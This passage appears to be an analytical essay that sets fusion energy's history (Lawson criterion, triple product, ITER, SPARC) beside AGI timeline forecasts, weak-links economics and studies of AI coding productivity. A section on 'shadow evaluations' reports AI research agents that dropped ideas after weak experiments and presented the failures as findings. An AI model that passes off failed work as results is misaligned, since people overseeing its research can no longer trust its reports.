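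In 1955, the physicist J. D. Lawson calculated the conditions under which fusion would release a useful amount of energy. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, explain his reasoning in modern terms. It involves the plasma's density n, its temperature T and its energy confinement time τ, which is roughly how long the plasma keeps its heat. The gain, Q, is the fusion power divided by the heating power that comes from outside. At a steady temperature, heating balances losses:

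(f + 1/Q) × n²Rε/4 = 3nT/τ + Cn²√T

R describes how readily the nuclei react at temperature T, and ε is the energy from each reaction, so n²Rε/4 is the fusion power in a cubic metre of plasma. The helium nuclei carry a fraction f of this power, about a fifth, and leave it in the plasma as heat. The neutrons escape with the rest. Outside heating adds 1/Q times the fusion power. On the right, the first term is heat leaking out, and the second is energy lost as radiation, where C is a constant. Dividing by n² and rearranging gives:

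nTτ = 3T² / ((f + 1/Q)Rε/4 − C√T)

The left side is the triple product. At about 170 million degrees, an idealised plasma needs a triple product of roughly 5 × 10^20 keV·s/m³ for a gain of 1. At ignition, the helium nuclei supply all the heat, so 1/Q is zero and the requirement is about 3 × 10^21. A sixfold increase takes the plasma from breaking even to needing no outside heat. The temperature and nτ needed for ignition are usually called the Lawson criterion. Real machines need more, because their plasmas are uneven and contain impurities.

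The triple product alone doesn't determine the gain, because R also depends on temperature. Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that higher density can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither higher density nor longer confinement can make up for the wrong temperature. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) in New Jersey achieved the highest triple product of any tokamak in an experiment whose plasma was hotter than is ideal, and its gain was only 0.16. The Joint European Torus (JET) in Britain later reached a gain of 0.63 with a triple product about 40% lower.

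### How the record rose and stopped

The tokamak became the leading design after the Soviet machine T-3 produced impressive results in the late 1960s. These are some of the records in Wurzel and Hsu's data, with the average doubling time between them:

| Year | Tokamak | Triple product | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3 | 2.0 × 10^16 | |
| 1976 | PLT | 3.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 years |
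| 1984 | Alcator C | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1.5 years |
| 1995 | TFTR | 7.9 × 10^20 | 4.0 years |

No tokamak has beaten the triple product reached in 1995. The triple product had doubled about 15 times in the 26 years before that, close to the 14 doublings in METR's series of time horizons. That long run of doublings did not guarantee more. However, growth in the triple product had been slowing for years before it stopped, while time horizons have recently grown faster than before.

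A forecaster in 1984 who extended the trend from T-3 through Alcator C would have expected a triple product of 7.4 × 10^21 by about 1991. That is the projected performance of ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, which is due to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039. The forecast would have been wrong by nearly half a century, even though the triple product was the right measure to track.

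*Unveiling the steady progress toward fusion energy gain* (2021), a summary of a talk by Wurzel, describes less steady growth after the 1990s, followed by a jump at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser laboratory in California. NIF reached a triple product of 1.1 × 10^22 in 2014 and 1.7 × 10^22 in 2017. The second figure is more than 20 times TFTR's record, although laser fusion needs a higher triple product to ignite.

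Then the triple product stopped tracking progress at NIF, just as laser fusion made its most important advance. In August 2021, one shot (a single firing of the lasers) had a slightly lower triple product than the 2017 record but released about 25 times as much energy. The fuel was more than twice as hot and had started to ignite. Ignited fuel flies apart sooner, which shortens the confinement time, so better shots can have lower triple products. Wurzel and Hsu end NIF's triple-product series with that shot and follow NIF's gain instead.

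### Gain in the fuel and electricity for the grid

JET's best result, in 1997, was 16 megawatts of fusion power. Wurzel and Hsu compare this with 26 megawatts of heating, which gives a gain of 0.63. A sceptical 2022 essay in the review Inference puts the brief peak at 0.67 and the best sustained gain at about 0.4. These figures include only the heat that went into the plasma, not the electricity for JET's magnets or the losses in its heating equipment. A reader's comment under an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists puts JET's total demand at 700 megawatts. If that is right, the fusion power was about 2% of the electrical power JET used.

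NIF's best shot in Wurzel and Hsu's data shows the same gap more clearly. In April 2025, the lasers delivered 2.1 megajoules to the target, and the fuel released 8.6 megajoules, a gain of 4.1. But NIF's lasers turn less than 1% of their electricity into light, according to Inference, so the shot used more than 210 megajoules of electricity. The fusion energy was at most about 4% of that, and it came out as heat. A power station could turn less than half of that heat into electricity.

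The choice of denominator can also change whether an experiment counts as breaking even. For the August 2021 shot, Wurzel and Hsu divide the fusion energy by the laser energy and get 0.69. Inference divides it by the energy of the X-rays that reached the fuel capsule, about a fifth of the laser energy, and gets more than 3.

A simple calculation shows how much gain a tokamak power station would need. Suppose the heating equipment uses 100 megawatts of electricity and delivers half of it to the plasma, and turbines turn 40% of all the resulting heat back into electricity. Ignoring magnets, pumps and cooling, the balance is:

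| Gain in the plasma | Total heat (MW) | Electricity generated (MW) | Left for the grid (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 82 | 33 | −67 |
| 1 | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| 4 | 250 | 100 | 0 |
| 10 | 550 | 220 | 120 |
| 20 | 1,050 | 420 | 320 |

"Breakeven" in the physicists' sense is thus well short of breakeven for a power station. At a gain of 10, a station would use almost half its own output. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that practical power needs a gain of at least about 20 with magnetic confinement and about 100 with lasers, which are less efficient.

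### What else a power station needs

Even a gain of 20 would leave several problems unsolved. Wurzel and Hsu write that economics and social acceptance are as important as energy gain, and that these depend partly on fuel supply, materials, maintenance and regulation. They note that most private fusion companies have chosen designs with lower triple products than the leading tokamaks and lasers because the companies expect those designs to make cheaper or more acceptable power stations.

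Tritium is the scarce part of the fuel. It decays with a half-life of about 12 years and hardly exists in nature, so a power station would have to breed its own by letting neutrons from the plasma strike lithium. Each fusion reaction consumes one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron. Some neutrons are inevitably lost, so the station also needs a material that multiplies them, and it has to recover unburned fuel. Inference reports that a large tokamak such as JET needs at least 100 milligrams of tritium for each shot. A JET shot in 2021 released 59 megajoules, which required burning only about 0.1 milligrams.

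The neutrons carry four-fifths of the energy. They weaken the surrounding structure and make it radioactive, while heat and particles from the plasma wear away the inner wall. JET's engineers replaced its carbon wall with beryllium and tungsten to imitate the wall then planned for ITER. This made JET more like a future reactor but lowered its performance, because atoms from the new wall contaminated the plasma. According to Inference, JET needed years to recover its earlier results with deuterium.

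A power station must also run for months, whereas JET's 59-megajoule shot lasted about five seconds, and the fusion power fell by a third during the shot. NIF can fire at full energy only once or twice a day. To produce 1,000 megawatts of heat from shots that matched NIF's best, a laser power station would have to fire about 116 times a second, each time at a new, precisely made capsule. The equipment would also have to be cheap enough for the station to compete with other sources of electricity.

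Fusion companies accept that the physics is only a start. In *Clarity and transparency on the path to fusion energy*, Pacific Fusion treats the Lawson criterion as a foundation and lists five further milestones on the way to affordable power.

### ITER and the private projects in 2026

ITER should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10, for several minutes at a time. It is an experiment that will send no electricity to the grid, as *World's largest engineering project begins to recreate the Sun's energy on Earth* (2025) explains. On 5 October 2026, staff celebrated the arrival of the last large component of the machine's core. Six of the core's nine sections are in place, and the last should follow in mid-2027, according to *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*, from the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal.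 Experiments with hydrogen and deuterium are due in 2034, and the deuterium-tritium experiments that could reach a gain of 10 are due in 2039.

Some of ITER's delay came from ordinary engineering problems that no measure of plasma performance could have predicted. *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, an October 2026 article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that tests in 2021 found leaks in the vessel's thermal shield. Stress from bending and welding, combined with chlorine left over from silver-plating, had cracked its cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of them and lifted an installed section back out for repairs. The newspaper puts the extra cost of the delay at about €5 billion and the total delay since the original schedule at about 18 years.

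Private companies hope to move faster with smaller machines. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC that uses stronger magnets than ITER's. SPARC's minimum goal is a gain of 2. In 2022, *Inference* reported that SPARC was due to make its first plasma in the mid-2020s. By February 2026, the company's marketing chief was promising to switch it on in 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The ‘Power Move’* (2026). POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion* reports that in July the chief executive said SPARC was about 80% complete but gave no new completion date.

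Shankland (2026) writes on the CFS blog, in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, that the company is confident SPARC will be the second machine in the world to pass breakeven, after NIF. CFS also plans a 400-megawatt power station in Virginia in the 2030s, and says Google has agreed to buy half the electricity. These are the developer's own claims, and neither SPARC nor the power station has run yet.

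Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire*, a French survey from early 2026, cites an international database of 116 public and 66 private fusion projects. It also reports that in February 2026 Helion Energy, an American company, became the first private developer to demonstrate measurable deuterium-tritium fusion. That is an advance for a private company, but TFTR and JET had produced megawatts of fusion power from the same fuel in the 1990s.

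### Does known physics bring a technology closer?

*AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. Physicists fully understand the laws that govern fusion. They have a blueprint that, according to the post, all scientists expect to work, and an international consortium is spending tens of billions of dollars to build it. When the post was written, AGI had no agreed theory and no design that most experts expected to work at any scale, and the largest AI projects cost tens of millions of dollars.

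The comparison of budgets no longer holds. POWER reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised $4 billion, about 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised. That puts the industry's total at around $13 billion, less than the leading AI companies were earning in a year by late 2025. When the post appeared, a commenter called the comparison unfair because it set the cost of a whole reactor programme against the cost of training a single AI model.

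The claim of an agreed blueprint confuses achieving a gain above 1 with supplying useful energy. When someone replied that there was no consensus that tokamaks would provide useful energy, the post's author answered that perhaps 99% of experts think a tokamak could achieve a gain above 1. Both statements can be true, since a tokamak with a gain of 2 would still consume more electricity than it produced. Scientists may agree on a design for ITER without having one for an affordable power station.

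Knowing the physical laws behind a technology is little help in predicting how long the engineering will take. This limits the post's strongest point, which is that AGI has no equivalent of fusion's physical laws. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that physicists explained the fusion reactions in the sun in 1939, at about the time others discovered uranium fission. Enrico Fermi's team had a working fission reactor three years later, in 1942, for about $50 million in today's money. Fusion also began with well-understood reactions, but its engineering has taken more than eighty years, and the United States alone has spent $35 billion on it.

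Another reply is that in fusion, physicists use the known laws mainly to estimate how hard the problem is and to rule out many designs. Without such laws for AGI, a forecaster can't rule out that it is very hard or that it is easy. This ignorance is a reason for a wide range of dates, including early ones, but the post treats it only as a reason for late ones. Developers have also improved AI for years without a theory that explains why their methods work so well.

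The replies also disagree about how the two fields have progressed compared with predictions. One reply says that experts are usually too optimistic about fusion and too pessimistic about AI. The post's author objects that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage in the nineteenth century. Predictions about AI have erred in both directions, depending on the period and the kind of AI, so neither pattern settles the comparison.

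Another reply is that uncontrolled fusion has existed for about 70 years, in hydrogen bombs, and the hard part is holding the reaction in the narrow range where it is steady and useful. On this view, AGI might be more like the bomb, because it would sustain itself once it existed. This may be right about the first AGI, but it is less convincing about an AI that a hospital or bank could rely on, which would need the same kind of control as a reactor.

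### Magnets, computing power and the triple product

The second argument is that predicting AGI from the supply of computation, as Cotra does, is like predicting fusion power from the date when factories can mass-produce the magnets. This argument seems to appear only in blog comments, where nobody has worked it out in detail. The commenter who states it most clearly also assumes that AGI will need new ideas that more computation won't provide.

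Magnets are an example of a necessary but insufficient input. A stronger field lets a smaller tokamak do the work of a larger one, which is the basis of SPARC. Inference mentions a test in which one of the new magnets reached an extremely strong field of 20 tesla. A forecaster could have predicted that result and still known little about when a tokamak would run with such magnets, breed its own tritium and sell electricity.

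More computing power has repeatedly produced better AI, including abilities that developers had not specifically designed, whereas no one expects a stockpile of magnets to turn into a fusion reactor. A critic who compares computing power to magnets therefore assumes what they need to prove, unless they can say which missing ingredient more computing power won't supply.

Newer forecasts also extrapolate measures of performance, and the triple product is a closer parallel to these than magnets are. Like a time horizon, it describes what a system achieved in a test. It rose through several generations of machines, and every increase was real progress. But it covered only the part of the problem that physicists could measure in a short experiment, which left out tritium supply, the life of the walls and the cost of the machine. METR's tasks have a similar limit, because they mostly measure work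 that a program can check.

The parallel shows how a forecast can fail, but not how likely this one is to fail. We know that the triple product was incomplete because physicists can list what a power station needs, but there is no agreed list for AGI. Messy work, judgement and learning from experience may be separate obstacles, like tritium and wall materials. Or they may improve along with the abilities that METR measures, in which case the time horizon is a much better guide to AGI than the triple product was to fusion power.

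### How AI development differs from fusion

A fusion reactor earns no money until it can supply electricity. JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power but powered no homes, and raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.6 brought in no customers. AI systems earned billions of dollars while they were still unreliable, because people can use a program that writes some of their code or answers some of their questions. This revenue helps to pay for the next model. Fusion researchers have to persuade governments or investors to pay for each machine long before it earns anything, so a disappointing decade can end a programme. AI keeps this advantage only as long as better models bring in enough extra revenue to cover their rising cost.

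AI researchers also learn from their experiments much sooner than fusion researchers do. ITER's builders began in 2006 and won't see its most important results before 2039. In Epoch AI's *AI in 2040*, a speaker explains that AI developers avoid very long training runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a run that starts later goes faster, and nobody wants to wait six months to start refining a model into a product. The largest runs are expensive, but researchers can try many ideas on small models first.

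The history of fusion suggests that fast feedback matters. NIF's early yields were much lower than computer simulations had predicted. Because each shot needs less than a quarter of a milligram of tritium, NIF's researchers could use the real fuel every time. They fired hundreds of shots with different capsules and laser pulses, and between 2010 and 2021 the best yield rose about 500-fold, from 2.5 kilojoules to 1.3 megajoules. JET's preparations for using tritium were so laborious that its two main deuterium-tritium campaigns were 24 years apart, and the second didn't match the first's record for power or gain. Inference attributes much of this difference to the amount of tritium each approach needs. The comparison is imperfect because NIF was also a new $5 billion machine, while JET was an old one whose later campaigns had other goals. Even so, it supports the view that AI, with far faster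 experiments than either, should get past technical obstacles sooner.

A third difference is that AI can help with its own development, which a tokamak can't. AI already writes much of its developers' code, though estimates of how much this speeds up research vary widely. The closest parallel in fusion is the heat that helium nuclei leave in the plasma. In Lawson's equation, this heating hardly matters at low gain, but becomes the main source of heat within a sixfold increase in the triple product. AI research could pass a similar threshold, as it does in some simulations of the AI Futures Model. But feedback can also run out of fuel or time. At NIF, the reaction blows the capsule apart before most of the fuel burns.

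These differences weaken the comparison, but the reason for fusion's long pause partly restores it. The usual way to improve a tokamak was to build a larger one, and the next one after TFTR and JET was too expensive for most countries to build alone. TFTR closed in 1997. ITER became a project of 35 countries that was supposed to cost $6 billion and be ready in 2016, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the later estimate at about $22 billion. The problems with JET's wall and ITER's pipes were technical, so money doesn't explain the whole pause. But the trend in the triple product had depended partly on ever larger machines, and it stopped when the next one took decades to pay for and build.

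This form of the bottleneck objection applies directly to AI, whose progress has also depended on each generation of models using much more computing power than the last. Fusion also illustrates the usual answer to the objection, which is to substitute another input for the scarce one. SPARC's builders are using stronger magnetic fields instead of a larger machine. If SPARC works, better technology will have avoided the expense of a giant machine, though about 30 years after the old record.

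The comparison with fusion does not support either an early or a late date for AGI. Specific problems delayed fusion, such as the scarcity of tritium, the behaviour of tungsten in a plasma and the price of a building-sized magnet system. AI does not face these problems, and a forecaster who adds 50 years to an AI timeline because fusion was 50 years late is also extrapolating from a single case. AI's inputs, including chips, electricity and compute for experiments, have their own growth rates and substitutes.

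## Whether higher test scores become finished work

AI's test scores could rise for years without a matching rise in finished work, just as fusion's record triple product rose for decades while fusion supplied no electricity. Critics have two main theories of why this could happen. One, from economics, is that output depends on many tasks, and the tasks AI can't do limit the value of those it can. The other, from the history of technology, is that inventions changed the economy only after people built products around them and reorganised their work.

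In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), proponents of both views agreed that AI would probably master existing benchmarks by 2028, but that high scores would not mean it could automate real work. They expected AI to keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029, unless strong AGI arrived first. The two camps disagree about what happens once an AI can do a whole job.

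### The weak-links argument

A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this example to explain weak links, the tasks that hold back everything that depends on them. He points out that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

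In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) turn the idea into a model of the US economy. Output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so every task is essential. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Firms automate a task when the two cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least three percentage points a year in the US data.

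In this model, better machines help little if they keep doing the same tasks. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic", so the exact figure is uncertain.

Suppose AI made software unlimited and free. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, puts the gain at only about 2% of economic output. The constant-elasticity formula shows where such a number comes from. If tasks that account for a share s of output become unlimited while the amounts of all other tasks stay fixed, output is multiplied by:

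(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Software is about 2% of US output, so at σ = 0.5 the multiple is 1/0.98, or 1.02. The table gives the multiple for larger shares. By Erdil's figures, 28% of US output goes to workers in jobs that people can do from home.

| Share of output that becomes unlimited | Elasticity 0.25 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
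| 2% (software) | 1.007 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 28% (jobs people can do from home) | 1.12 | 1.39 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, an AI that did unlimited amounts of all the work people can do from home would raise output by 39%. That would be an enormous change, but it means AGI could exist without the economy growing many times larger.

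The calculation holds the amount of every other kind of work constant. If the people and equipment that AI replaced moved to the remaining tasks and worked equally well there, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 4% for software and 93% for work done from home. The calculation also leaves out new inventions, which Jones and Tonetti include in their simulations. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes in about 2060, once machines take over the last weak links. They describe these numbers as preliminary.

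Some critics of these forecasts accept the weak-links argument but dispute the dates. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the fastest scenario Jones considers has growth of 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, mainly because they think automation will come sooner. The model can't settle this disagreement because it bases its speed of automation on past decades, and short timelines assume that AI will speed it up. The weak-links argument shows what follows if people still do some tasks, but forecasters have to estimate separately how long that will last.

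### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the second theory in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed society greatly over several decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing new methods, building products with them, deciding to use those products, and the slower changes in organisations, laws and habits that spread their effects. Each stage has its own speed limits. In slides for a World Bank talk, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: language models (a method), an AI code editor (a product), individuals who make simple apps with AI (early adoption), and extreme personalisation (adaptation).

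Test scores measure only progress in AI methods. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at recalling. A lawyer's most valuable work, such as preparing a court filing, has no single correct answer and is hard to score. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the work that is easiest to test is the least typical of a profession.

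A product can also fail after it passes its tests. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who wants an early warning. Such problems can take a long time to fix. Developers of self-driving cars needed data from real roads to improve the cars, but for safety they could expand the driving only gradually, and the process took more than two decades.

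Even a reliable product may bring little benefit until its users reorganise. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

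This theory is mainly about automating the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it isn't a reason to expect the first AGI to arrive late. They also doubt that "all economically valuable tasks" is a stable threshold. As machines take over a task, its price falls and people move to other work, some of it new, so an AI that could do every job of 2025 might not be able to do all the jobs that exist in 2045.

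*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, June 2026) applies the theory to the profession where AI's abilities are most advanced. It describes a software engineer's work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI has compressed the middle layer, which is writing the code. Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) blog summary lists what Narayanan and Kapoor think remains: deciding what to build, checking the result and being accountable for it, and understanding the code and the business well enough to do both. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that better AI alone won't overcome these obstacles.

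They go further in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), another blogger, and say there is enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches some threshold of ability. That claim is too strong, because employment figures from 2026 are good evidence that AI had not caused mass layoffs by then, but they can't show what a more capable system would do.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity". The main candidate for such a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and he said he was not very worried about it.

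### From code to software that people use

Software is a good place to test both theories because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

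The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Part of the rise was a company-wide trend that may have had other causes. To isolate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared how much developers' output changed after they started using AI tools with how much it changed over the same months for developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

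The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose too. But He and colleagues did not measure what the added code was worth.

The extra code strained code review, the next stage, as the weak-links argument predicts. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while its number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

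Both sides can cite this result, because human review was a bottleneck but the company loosened it within months by automating part of it. The AI reviews may be good enough to substitute for scarce human review, or the company may have lowered its standards, in which case the problems will appear later. The share of changes that developers had to undo stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain.

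The benefits also varied with the age of the code. In projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older projects the increase was 12%, too small to distinguish from zero. The older code also used older technology, so it's unclear which of the two mattered. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on what its developers could spend on the tools. An older bank or insurer with more old code would probably gain less.

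Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further, from lines of code to software that reaches users. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, multiplied developers' output as follows:

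| Measure of output | Multiple of earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which implies a very tight bottleneck. If the two inputs had equal weights, unlimited output from one stage would raise the next stage's output by at most 26%.

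In the model, scarce human effort accounts for all of the shrinkage, but some of it may come from how developers package their work. A programmer who writes twice as much code may publish larger releases rather than more of them, in which case the number of releases would understate the gain.

Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, to see whether the additional software was useful. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, an older download site. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. People may also have limited time for apps, in which case better software would mostly take users from other software. The data leave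 out programs that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

These two studies bear most directly on the automation of the economy, and they are strong evidence that counting code exaggerates AI's current effect on the economy. They are weaker evidence about when an automated coder will arrive, because a company could have an AI that does all its coding and still lack people to choose products and sell them. The estimate of 1.46 by He and colleagues is lower than the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo used in his August forecast, but Kokotajlo's figure is for engineers at leading AI companies, and the two numbers measure different things.

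### Research that its judges rejected

A company that automates AI research needs agents that can handle a whole project, including the parts no program can score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this with "shadow evaluations". They gave an AI agent the central question of a research paper that had not been published, so the agent could not look up the answer. The researchers who wrote the paper, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the result as they would a conference submission.

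One of the two questions was about the personas that language models adopt and how well researchers can control them. The other was how to detect when the data in a table have changed too much for an AI model's predictions from them to be reliable. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model access and separate computing credits. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People patched one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the research engineering. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

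The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, then presented the failures as findings. One judge said the agent had made "a huge leap" by trying a few signals and concluding that no signal could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

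AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. No draft passed in any of the 15 rounds of self-review, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can judge research more reliably than it can produce it, developers could train better agents by using those judgements as a reward. However, the AI reviewers rejected every draft, so nobody knows whether they can recognise good research.

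Other AI-written papers have passed peer review. One of three papers by a system from the company Sakana scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025, and a major language-research conference accepted a paper by Intology's system, which had some human help on the manuscript. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence because developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Conference reviewing is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of them.

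Shadow evaluations have weaknesses too. The judges knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was only two questions, although a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults. Narayanan and Kapoor both worked on the study, so it isn't an independent test of their theory, but the faults were plain enough that bias is unlikely to explain the rejections. The models are no longer the strongest available, but in METR's November tests of newer models, its staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This suggests the problem has persisted beyond at least one generation of models.

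The result matters most for the automation of AI research, where it affects some milestones more than others. The agents managed the engineering, which is all an automated coder has to do, but they lacked the research taste that a superhuman AI researcher also needs. In the AI Futures Model, the automated coder arrives first, so the study fits its account of the present. The study is harder to reconcile with forecasts that treat good coding as nearly the whole of AI research. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions rather than steady improvement on measures a computer can check.

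### How much people use AI

A technology can be widely adopted but lightly used. A survey cited in the Knight essay found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it rarely, so it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, and the implied gain in labour productivity was less than 1%. AI adoption looks faster than that of the personal computer, which 20% of adults had within three years of its mass-market launch. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and people may have used it for more hours.

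AI use has grown since 2024, especially among programmers. He and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of developers reported using AI daily in 2026. Slow adoption therefore can't explain much of the gap between code and releases. In most other occupations, adoption may still be the main limit. These figures are relevant only to the automation of the economy.

### What changes when AI can do the whole job

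Forecasters with short timelines can accept all of these findings, because the studies cover tools that still need a person to choose the task and check the result. AGI by definition would need much less of that help. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' growth forecasts to how seriously economists take weak links. Jones agrees that growth could explode if machines did everything.

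The weak-links formula itself supports this reply. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 90% of all tasks multiplies output by ten, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten again. Because most of the gain comes at the end, gains today would be small whether the last tasks are automated in five years or in fifty.

Some tasks still need a person because AI is bad at them, as the agents were at judging research. These weak links delay AGI, but they can't limit it after it arrives, because an AI that still had them wouldn't be AGI. Other tasks need a person because customers, courts or regulators insist on one. A hospital, for example, may want a doctor to be responsible for a diagnosis however accurate the AI is. Such requirements could slow the automation of the economy for decades without delaying AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's list contains both kinds of task. Understanding a codebase is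 an ability, while being accountable for it depends partly on what other people will accept.

Physical work is a third case, because a purely cognitive AGI would still need factories, laboratories and robots. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after automating AI research, but says hardly anyone has worked out how fast such AI could build particular technologies. The one public example it gives is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in size within weeks in an economy with abundant robot labour. That example favours the optimists but assumes the robots already exist.

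The reply about time lags is weaker as a defence of short timelines. He et al. found that the gain from AI grew from 1.51 times a developer's earlier output after three months to 1.99 times after nine, so early measurements understate the eventual effect. But electricity's effects lagged by decades, so a lag can explain why a capable technology has done little so far without implying that its effects will come soon. Demirer et al.'s results also give a reason for caution, because the most autonomous tools seem to have added many commits but few releases, although they were also the newest. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and interactive agents by a further 20%, which together account for roughly the whole 30% increase.

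### Results that would count against each side

Repeated shadow evaluations would be the clearest test of whether AI research can be automated. Kirgis and colleagues plan more of them, with newer models and more papers. If the original authors began to accept most of the agents' work, it would be hard to argue that research judgement resists automation. If time horizons on checkable tasks grew from hours to months while authors kept rejecting the agents' work for the same reasons, time horizons would be a poor guide to automated research, and forecasts that rely on them should move later.

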